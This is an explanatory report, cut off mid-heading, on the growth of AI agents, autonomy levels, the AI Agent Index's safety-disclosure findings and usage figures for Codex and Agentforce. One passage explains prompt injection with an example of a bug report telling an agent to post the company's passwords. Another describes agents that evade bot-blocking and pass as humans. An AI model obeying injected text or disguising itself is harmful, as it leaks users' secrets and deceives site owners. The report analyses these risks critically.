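# The growth of deployed AI agents and the move of multi-agent systems into production

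## What AI agents and multi-agent systems are, and how they became products

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent can search the web, run programs and edit files until the job is finished. A multi-agent system uses two or more agents on one task. In 2023, both were mostly research prototypes that programmers ran on their own machines. By 2026, every major AI developer sold agents, and some agents ran in multi-agent systems.

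Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and compares two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what the user gets. Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which describes what controls the steps. Under Anthropic's definition, a chain of model calls that a programmer fixed in advance is a "workflow", not an agent. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed that distinction in *Building effective agents*, complaining that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else shares their definition.

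Counting agents requires a rule that can be checked, and the count depends on the threshold that rule sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required, among other things, that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, and that it be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

### One agent and one bug

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text and produces more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the model can only produce text, it requests a tool by writing a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs, such as a command to run, in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's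 next input. The cycle then repeats.

Anthropic published a worked example of an agent in January 2025, using its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task came from SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. Anthropic deliberately kept the scaffold minimal, giving the model a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

The scaffold pasted the bug report into the prompt as the goal, and the report included steps for reproducing the fault. The prompt also suggested a rough plan, which the model was free to depart from. The model first used a tool call to request a list of the project's files, and the scaffold returned it. The model then wrote a short script to trigger the bug and ran it, and the error appeared. It edited the source code, ran the script again to check whether the error was gone, and submitted its work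 after 12 steps. The project's own tests, which the model had never seen, then passed.

Other runs were longer, some over 100 turns. A run ended when the model submitted a solution or when the accumulated text passed 200,000 tokens, the most the model could take in. Because the grading tests were hidden, the model often treated a failed solution as a success and stopped.

Small choices in the scaffold matter a good deal. Anthropic's editing tool replaced a passage only if it occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the tool returned an error message, and the model could try again. The scaffold described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a similar loop, in which the model takes one action and gets one result each turn, followed by a reminder of how many tokens remain.

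### The same bug with a team

Suppose the bug is in a very large project. In a multi-agent system, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the bug report and divides the work. It starts one subagent to search the code for the faulty function and another to write the script that reproduces the error. It passes both results to a third, which fixes the bug, and perhaps asks a fourth to review the fix. The orchestrator then combines their work and submits it.

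Each subagent runs the same loop as the single agent did, with its own instructions and history. Separate histories are useful because the subagent that reads 200 files does not fill up the history of the one that makes the repair. But the repairing subagent has only the information in the orchestrator's message, so it lacks any detail the orchestrator leaves out.

In Anthropic's description of this pattern, quoted by the training site AI Hero, a central model "dynamically breaks down tasks" and delegates them to workers. Anthropic classifies the pattern as a workflow, which makes sense when each worker is a model call that returns a single piece of text. If the workers instead choose their own tool calls until their parts are done, they are agents, and the whole is a multi-agent system.

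### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they leave to their users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most widely used scale for this, and defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another agent, so an orchestrator is the user of its subagents. The idea of such a scale is old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has one for self-driving.

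| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the agent must offer | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps when called | Invocation or approval before each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | Handover in both directions, shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
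| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles and consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin, a software engineering agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

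(OpenAI's product called Operator sits at L2, although "operator" is the name of the user's role at L1.)

An L1 agent working on the bug suggests a line of code when the programmer asks for one. At L2, the programmer might write the test while the agent looks for the fault, and either can take over the other's work. An L3 agent does the repair but asks the programmer which of two fixes they prefer. An L4 agent asks only before doing something consequential, such as merging the change into the main code, and an L5 agent merges the change without asking.

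Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The level can also differ between a framework and an agent built on it. For example, Anthropic's bug-fixing agent ran on the benchmark until it submitted or reached its context limit, which is close to L5, yet Feng and colleagues place SWE-agent, the framework it was built on, at L4. The level describes a particular way of running an agent, so a product with adjustable permissions can span several levels.

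An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose assessing it from the code that runs the agent, without running the agent itself. Feng and colleagues reply that code does not capture how user and agent interact. They would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add help in stages until the agent passes some threshold. The least help it needs to pass would determine its level. This seems to bring capability back into the measurement, because a weak agent designed to work alone would fail without help and be rated below the level it was designed for.

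### Prototype, pilot and production

A prototype is built to show that something can work. A pilot is a limited trial, with few users or a narrow set of tasks, that helps an organisation decide whether to continue. Production means regular use by real users for real work. The bug-fixing agent on its benchmark was a prototype. It would be in a pilot if one team in a company let it attempt minor bugs for two months. It would be in production if the company routinely sent it every new bug report.

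Being on sale is different from being in production. Staufer and colleagues' index includes only publicly accessible products that work with minimal configuration, which is sensible for a catalogue. But a product can meet those criteria while all its customers are still running pilots, and an agent that a bank built for its own staff can be in production for years without qualifying.

### Connections, identity and oversight

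An agent in production needs access to other people's software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Without a common format, a developer has to write a separate connection for each pairing of agent and tool. With MCP, the owner of a tool runs a small server program that lists what the tool can do and what inputs it needs. The scaffold fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server.

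Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other, even when different companies built them. An agent publishes a "card", a machine-readable description of its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and receive progress reports and results, without access to the first agent's tools or model. The bug-fixing agent might open the company's bug tracker through MCP and use A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a fault that the supplier's code caused.

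Every such connection brings in outside text, such as the contents of a web page, which the model receives in the same stream as the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For example, a bug report could include a line telling the agent to copy the company's passwords into a public comment. An agent that can read the password file and post comments could carry out that instruction, while a chatbot with no tools could do little with it.

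If that happened, the company would want to know which agent did it. Agent identity means the credentials and records that show which agent is acting, who runs it and whom it is acting for. Without them, the log may show only that a programmer's account posted a comment. Delegation means giving an agent specific, limited authority, for instance to edit one project but not to publish it. An agent registry lists the agents an organisation runs, with their owners and permissions. Oversight is how people approve, watch, correct and stop agents. The controls in the table above are all forms of oversight, and there are fewer of them towards L5.

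### The prototypes of 2023, and what changed

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, released AutoGPT in March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a name, a role and a goal with up to five sub-goals. GPT-4 then broke the goal into smaller tasks, and the scaffold carried out its requests to search the web or save files and fed the results back. This was the loop described above, and it became very popular with programmers within days. AutoGPT often repeated steps without making progress, and the user paid for each step because it required a call to GPT-4.

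Research groups were meanwhile building frameworks for teams of agents. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which came largely out of Microsoft Research, describes a basic team of two. An assistant agent writes code, and a "user proxy" agent runs the code or asks a person for input, then sends back the result. The agents reply to each other automatically until a stopping condition applies, such as an agreed closing word or a maximum number of replies. In larger groups, a manager agent picks the next speaker and sends that agent's message to the others. Wu and colleagues reported better results than several alternatives on competition mathematics problems, but these are bounded tasks with answers that can be checked. AutoGen was a kit for developers, who still had to build products with it.

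*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly early agents did at longer tasks. It is a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps of searching, reading and calculating. (One of its authors worked at AutoGPT.) Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, level 2 roughly five to ten, and level 3 any number. AutoGPT running on GPT-4 scored 14.4%, 0.4% and 0% on the three levels. People scored 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3%, and were slightly faster than AutoGPT on level 1. GPT-4 without tools scored 2.6% on level 2, so the agent loop had made results worse there. When a person chose the tools, GPT-4 reached 30.3% on level 1 and 9.7% on level 2. GPT-4 evidently had some of the ability needed, but AutoGPT failed to draw it out. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called the model was responsible.

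*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined how agents failed, testing 27 models in eight settings that ranged from databases to a simulated household. The most common reason for an unfinished task was that the agent used up its turns or kept repeating itself, which accounted for 68% of outcomes on questions about a large store of linked facts. In the database setting, 53% of attempts ended because the model's output was in the wrong format, and in the household setting, 64% ended because the model chose an action that did not exist. The test itself may have caused some of the repetition, since it cut the history to about 3,500 tokens by dropping the oldest messages, and an agent with no record of a failed attempt is apt to make it again.

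Longer tasks also fail more often because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Small gains in reliability thus let an agent finish much longer tasks, and the formula no longer applies if the agent notices and repairs its own errors. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) also attributes the problem to errors that compound over long sequences, such as timeouts, changed web pages and permission errors, but calls it a fundamental limitation of the architecture that better models alone would not fix.

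The record up to early 2025 counts against that stronger claim. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, answered 64.2% of GAIA's 165 public questions. AutoGPT's 2023 scores work out at about 5% overall. The comparison is rough, because the scaffold and the set of questions differ and the public answers had been online since 2023. Better models probably account for most of the gain. On the leaderboard, GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% in one scaffold and 50.3% in another, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it by more than 14 points when both used the same scaffold. Anthropic reviewed its own bug-fixing logs and found that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions where they had repeated a mistake, though the company gave no counts. That model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, against a previous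 best of 45%.

Developers had also begun to train models to use tools. AutoGPT's prompt had to tell GPT-4 what format to reply in, and a malformed reply wasted a step. From June 2023 OpenAI offered models trained to produce tool calls in a fixed format, and other developers followed. Later, models were trained on specific tools. According to bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, a software company's account of its own agent, Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 4 Sonnet on the two tools bloop gave it, and bloop got its best results by removing its custom tools.

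The remaining change was the ability to control a computer through its screen. Anthropic released a model that could do this in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with coordinates to click or text to type, and the scaffold carries out the action and sends a new picture. Such an agent can use a shop's website or an old accounting program that other software can't connect to, but it gets stuck at logins and payment pages. Feng and colleagues placed Operator at L2, the level at which the user can take over at any moment.

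## What agent products exist: evidence from public inventories

By the end of 2025, so many companies sold agents like Operator that deciding which ones to count required research. The most detailed inventory is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues describe 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2026. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems up to 31 December 2024.

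Inventories like these are good evidence of what companies sell and what they tell the public about it, but poor evidence of how widely the products are used, because each product gets one entry whether it has ten customers or ten million.

### How 95 candidates became 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues began by asking research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions such as which were "the most significant AI agents currently available", and got 95 candidates. They then checked for gaps by comparing the list with the 2024 edition, an academic leaderboard and a directory of more than 600 products, and by consulting two experts on the Chinese market.

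Each candidate then had to meet criteria for agency, impact and practicality. To meet the agency criteria, an agent had to make three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, reach at least L2 on the autonomy scale, and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds.

A product met the impact criterion if it was popular, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer belonged to a recognised group, such as the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Popularity meant at least 10,000 web searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

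To meet the practicality criteria, an agent had to be publicly accessible, need minimal set-up and be able to do general-purpose tasks. The last requirement probably explains why several well-known agents were excluded, including the coding agents Devin and Cursor and the legal agent Harvey. Anthropic also sells Claude Code for programming, but it was included because it can do general tasks by writing code. Devin can presumably do some of these tasks too, so deciding which agents qualify takes judgement.

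The requirement of public access has larger consequences because it excludes every in-house agent, including those that AI developers run inside their own companies, which Staufer and colleagues describe as much more opaque. The 30 products could therefore be a small part of all the agents in production, and the index would not show this.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, and found no public information for 227 of them. Each person filled in the same group of fields for every agent to keep the standard consistent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the two resolved discrepancies in 37 fields. That low count is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because reviewers who see a finished entry are more likely to agree with it than if they had filled in the field themselves.

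The index's entries are based on public documents, such as product manuals, demonstrations and terms of service. The researchers sometimes opened accounts to look at an interface, but they ran no tests, so the index mostly records what developers say their agents do. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

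### Why 67 and 30 do not measure growth

The number of agents listed fell by more than half in the year between the two editions because the inclusion rules changed. For the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues set no threshold for popularity or company size, and 18 of their 67 systems came from university research groups. They included robotics and scientific research systems, and used their discretion to add a few that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as Google's Project Mariner. Staufer and colleagues wanted to cover fewer agents in more depth, and only nine of their fields are the same as in 2024.

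Looser rules give much larger totals. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, a paper about the agent platform Agentverse, cites a March 2026 snapshot that counted 36,338 agents on that platform, or 34.8% of all catalogued agents, which implies a total of about 104,000. The paper also cites a press release in which Fetch.ai, the company behind Agentverse, claimed more than two million agents in its wider ecosystem. A listing on such a platform may be a short script that someone registered and then abandoned. Depending on the rule, counts of agents from around the start of 2026 are therefore 30, 600, about 104,000 or more than two million.

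Release dates are somewhat better evidence of growth. About half of the systems in the 2024 edition first came out in the second half of that year. In the 2025 edition, 24 of the 30 agents came out or gained major agent features during 2024 and 2025. Both editions conclude that releases are speeding up.

However, each edition lists only products still available at its cut-off. An agent that launched in 2023 and closed in 2024 appears in neither edition, so recent launches will seem more numerous than earlier ones even if the launch rate is steady. The figure of 24 also includes older products that gained new features, such as ChatGPT, which dates from 2022. A proper measure would apply the same rule to the whole market at two dates and also count closures.

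The acceleration is probably still real, although the editions can't be used to calculate a growth rate. OpenAI had no agent that could operate a web browser until it released Operator in January 2025. By December it had two in the index, ChatGPT Agent and a browser called ChatGPT Atlas.

### What the 30 agents are

Staufer and colleagues sort the agents by how people use them. Chat agents work inside a conversation, browser agents operate web pages or whole devices, and businesses use platforms to set up enterprise agents for their own processes.

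| Type | Agents | Examples | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce | L1–L2 during set-up, L3–L5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website come from 22 developers. OpenAI makes five of them and Google three. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the agents, and companies incorporated in China make five. The other four come from Germany (SAP and n8n), Norway (Opera) and the Cayman Islands (Manus). In the 2024 edition, 45 of 67 systems came from the United States, but that edition relied only on English descriptions. Staufer and colleagues also read Mandarin documents, so language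 is less likely to have biased their results, though they could still have missed products documented in Japanese or Korean.

The index's autonomy levels need careful interpretation because they come from product documents. Kevin Feng, an author of the index who helped devise the five-level scale, recommended staged trials in an earlier paper. Some products also span several levels. Claude Code runs from L1 to L4, depending on whether the user has told it to go ahead without asking, and ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4.

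The level of human oversight of enterprise agents changes after setup. An employee typically uses a visual canvas, sometimes with AI help, to set the agent's triggers, permitted actions and limits. Once the agent is live, an incoming email or a changed database record can start it when nobody is present. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

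Browser agents usually involve the user at the start of a task and leave them little to do afterward. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent gave users no way to intervene during a task, which is much less control than users have with Operator, an L2 agent.

Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 products depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This is a slight overstatement, because they also report that Chinese developers, who make five of the 30, run their own models. For most of the other products, a price rise, a service failure or a new safety fault at one of the three companies could affect many agents at once. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose between models, which reduces the first two risks. The concentration also has an advantage, since a handful of models is easier to evaluate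 than 30.

Twenty of the 30 agents, including 12 of the 13 enterprise platforms, support MCP, the format for connecting agents to tools. Only six, all enterprise platforms, support A2A, the format for connecting agents to one another. Almost every agent needs tools, while few yet need to deal with another company's agent. This is a likelier reason for the gap than A2A being five months newer.

The six are not a count of multi-agent systems, because an orchestrator that starts subagents inside one product does not need A2A, and a platform can support A2A without any customer using it. The best public inventory of agents has almost no information on multi-agent systems, since none of its 45 fields records whether a product divides work among several agents.

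### What developers disclose about safety

The index's most quoted result is that 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. Each agent had eight of these fields, including built-in protections, internal safety tests and outside testing. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight filled, while Manus and the Moonshot AI agent each had one filled.

The total is a rough measure of secrecy, because two of the eight fields, capability test scores and known incidents, are for something else. An empty incident field may just mean that nothing has gone wrong in public. Claude Code gets full marks partly because it has an incident to list, a cyber espionage campaign.

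Developers disclose no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there is no information about outside testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues contrast this with developers' openness about capabilities. The contrast is weak for test results, since only nine agents have published capability scores, compared with five that have internal safety results. It is stronger for product features, which companies have good reason to advertise.

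ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use each have their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's risks and how it tested for them. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, these are the only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy that have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Most other developers that publish safety evaluations rely on tests of the underlying model. Those tests are a poor guide to how an agent will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

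Even the figure of four may be too high. Staufer and colleagues print their entry for Claude Code in full as a sample. The evidence of safety evaluation in that entry is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that Claude Code can run on.

Published safety information was more common in the 2025 edition than in the 2024 edition, but the increase could come entirely from leaving out small developers. In the 2024 edition, 13 of 67 systems (19%) had a public safety policy, and under 10% had public results from internal safety tests. In the 2025 edition, half of the agents had a published safety framework and 17% had results from internal tests. The 2025 criteria favour large companies, and Casper and colleagues had already noticed that most of the systems with formal safety testing came from a few large companies.

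An empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, either. Staufer and colleagues separate "none found", where they saw no public information, from "none", where they confirmed that the thing did not exist. A company might show its test results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot discloses that Breeze went through penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, but not the methods or results. Only one of the five Chinese agents comes with a published safety framework, but the other developers may have internal ones.

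It is just as easy to read too much into a filled field. The index involved no testing, so a filled field is evidence that a document exists, but only weak evidence that a safeguard works. Perplexity, for example, has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, yet in 2025 security researchers still found several ways to use prompt injection against its Comet browser.

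### Stopping an agent, and recognising one

Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Another four can run autonomously but have no documented stop control: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only way to stop one misbehaving agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Even without a documented stop control, a company that runs n8n's open-source framework on its own server can always shut the server down. That is still a worse control than a stop button, especially for an employee who has no access to the server.

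A person has to see what an agent is doing to know when to stop it. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions and visible reasoning, and six more show a summary. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can follow an individual run.

Requests for approval also vary with the type of agent. Three command-line agents for programmers ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Browser agents ask least often, which is understandable because asking before each click would make them slower than doing the job by hand, but they are also the most exposed to text written by strangers.

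People outside the user's organisation also have trouble telling when an agent is present. When a program opens a web page, it sends a short text naming itself, called a user-agent string, and the site also sees the internet address the request came from. The text is easy to fake, but if the developer publishes both the text and the agent's range of addresses, a site can check one against the other. Developers do this for seven of the 30 agents, and only ChatGPT Agent goes further by signing its requests cryptographically. Six other agents send text that resembles Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

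Staufer and colleagues also found 21 agents with no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave that disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

Some of this concealment is deliberate. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to keep out of all or part of their sites, but agents that carry out tasks for users often ignore it. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity defends ignoring the file by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something a user has asked for. Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and has sued the company.

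Perplexity has a point about access, because robots.txt was meant for programs that copy whole sites, and a person who sends an assistant to one page is doing something different. But an agent could identify itself and still claim the right to enter, so the argument doesn't show that an assistant should be indistinguishable from a person. A site that can recognise agents can also block them, so a developer that identifies its agent honestly may end up with a worse product than one that does not.

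### The main products in 2026

OpenAI alone announced three more kinds of agent in the second half of 2026. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, reports that one of them, ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July. It gathers material from a user's apps and files, produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and can spend hours on a task by splitting it into smaller steps. On 16 November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software.

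The larger departure came on 29 September, when OpenAI announced "dots", which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". According to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Most agents in the 2025 index began work when a user typed a request or a preset event occurred, whereas a dot is supposed to deliver work before the user thinks to ask. OpenAI also describes permissions and a process for approving actions, which suggests that dots are closer to L4 than L5. By November, OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* page listed dots as a product next to ChatGPT and Codex.

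Counting products is also hard because companies rename and merge them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* reports that on 22 April 2026 Google renamed Vertex AI, its platform for building AI software, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google also merged Agentspace into Gemini Enterprise. Agentspace was one of the 95 candidates for the 2025 index, so a later inventory could record it as gone even though customers still have much the same product.

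Amazon had at least three products among the candidates and none in the final 30. Its December 2026 announcements suggest why, since most were for companies that build and run agents. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division extended its security service, Continuum, to cover agents and introduced Greenlight, a service for keeping agents within set rules. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) also describes Ergo, a model that is designed for long tasks and that companies can download and run themselves. None of these is a ready-to-use agent, so an inventory of such agents poorly reflects Amazon's part in the business.

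The last column of the table below gives the date up to which each row is complete enough to use. Rows that end in December 2025 follow the index and omit anything the developer released later.

| Developer | Main agent products | Features for several agents | Row runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex; ChatGPT Work (9 July 2026); dots (29 September 2026) | Specialist dots for organisations, also offered through Microsoft's Agent 365 | November 2026 |
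| Google | Gemini; Gemini CLI; Gemini Enterprise, now including Agentspace (22 April 2026) | A2A (April 2025) | April 2026 |
| Amazon | Bedrock Agents, Nova Act and Q Business (all by December 2025); Ergo, a model for agents (December 2026) | Not recorded | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude; Claude Code (24 February 2025, general release 22 May 2025) | Not recorded | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agents built with Copilot Studio | Not recorded | December 2025 |
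| Meta | None among the 95 candidates | Not recorded | December 2025 |
| Chinese developers | Alibaba's Mobile-Agent; ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop; MiniMax Agent; Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer; Z.ai's AutoGLM | Not recorded | December 2025 |

The column on several agents is mostly empty because the index has no field for the subject, and an entry there does not necessarily describe a multi-agent system. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reports that users will soon be able to control several dots. A person who uses one dot for travel and another for invoices has two agents but no multi-agent system, because the dots share no task.

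## How many people and firms use agents: figures from the providers

Some companies that sell agents publish usage and revenue figures, which product inventories don't show. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had reported tens of millions of weekly users, and Salesforce had reported more than a billion dollars a year in agent subscriptions. These figures are good evidence that use is growing fast, and a rough guide to its scale. They can't be added up to get a total number of agents, because each company counts something different. They also give little information about how independently the agents work or whether the work is worth its cost.

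Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Every metric in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's research paper on Codex, came from OpenAI itself, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. All six authors had an OpenAI affiliation, two of them as paid contractors. Companies seem unlikely to invent numbers. The bigger problem is that they choose which measures to publish and when.

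### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, released in April 2025, has the best public series of user counts. It had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at more than 5 million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development.

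Use therefore grew by a factor of 5 / 1.6 ≈ 3.1 in 90 days. The doubling time is 90 × ln 2 / ln 3.1, or about 55 days. Both counts are minimums, and two counts aren't enough to tell whether growth was steady, so the estimate is no more precise than "about two months".

Estimates of Codex's growth since the start of the year vary more. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) gives about 600,000 weekly users in early 2026, which implies more than eightfold growth by June. OpenAI claims more than sixfold growth since February in its June post, and Johnston and colleagues report more than fivefold growth in the first half of the year. These figures are all minimums, so they don't contradict each other.

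On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. It then began to publish one count for both products, so later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Over 1.6 million | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
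| 16 July | Over 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| End of September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The figure for 12 July, from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, suggests that Codex's user growth had slowed before the merger. At the spring's pace, Codex alone would have had about 8.3 million users by then. The actual count was 6 million, even including a second product's users, which implies a doubling time of about five months.

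The count then rose by half in four days. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the 9 million but says nobody outside OpenAI could tell what the number meant, because OpenAI had not defined "active" or separated existing Codex users from ChatGPT users trying the new features for the first time. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits at each milestone and suspended a five-hour cap on paid plans, which encouraged people to run more tasks.

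The latest figure is more than 35 million weekly users, which OpenAI announced at its developer conference at the end of September, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Comparing it with June's 5 million would overstate Codex's growth, because the later number includes another product. The comparison with mid-July is fairer, since both counts cover the same two products. It shows almost fourfold growth in eleven weeks, if OpenAI kept its definition the same.

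Thirty-five million is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also announced that 2.5 million businesses use its products, but that figure would include businesses that use only the chatbot.

### Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Agentforce platform lets companies set up agents for jobs such as answering customers' questions. Salesforce has measured Agentforce by deals, recurring revenue and a unit it created.

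Salesforce (2025) reported more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, or contracts, by the end of October 2025, of which just over 9,500 were paid. The Business Engineer put the total at 29,000 by February 2026. That figure probably includes unpaid deals, so comparing it with the 9,500 would exaggerate growth. A customer can also sign a deal and never put an agent into production. Salesforce reported that accounts in production rose 70% in a quarter but did not say how many there were.

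Annual recurring revenue is the value of current subscriptions scaled up to a year. It shows commitment better than a count of deals does, because customers are paying, but it exceeds the money received so far. Apps Run The World's *Agentforce turns into super agent with 1b in estimated revenue* estimates that recurring revenue of $1.5 billion could mean a little over $1 billion of actual revenue by the end of 2026.

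| Quarter ending | Agentforce recurring revenue | Agentic work units in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $0.5 billion | About 0.5 billion (implied by later growth rate) |
| January 2026 | $0.8 billion | 0.77 billion |
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion, with more products included | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | Not published | 7.2 billion |

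SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the $800 million figure in February. The July figure was the first to include Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's messaging service Slack, and a product called Headless 360 (Salesforce, 2026), so some of the rise from $1.2 billion may come from reclassifying existing revenue. Even with these additions, Agentforce's recurring revenue was about 3% of the $46 billion in revenue that Salesforce expected for the year.

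On 2 December 2026, Salesforce published quarterly results with no revenue figure for Agentforce, after giving one in each of the previous four quarters. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, offers two possible reasons. The first is that agent revenue is hard to isolate because Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into licences that customers already buy. The second, noted by the news outlet Semafor, is that companies tend to drop a metric when it no longer supports the story they want to tell.

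Bundling is a plausible reason. In May, Salesforce (2026) redrew its revenue categories, saying that Agentforce was now part of every application, and named one of the two new categories "Agentforce Apps". *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that by September the company had taken the name off its top products again. If a customer buys a sales package that includes agents, how much of the price to assign to the agents is an accounting choice. But Salesforce had been making that choice for a year, so bundling doesn't fully explain why it stopped in December. Revenue was rising when Salesforce last published the figure, and the lack of newer figures is not evidence that it fell.

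### What a work unit counts

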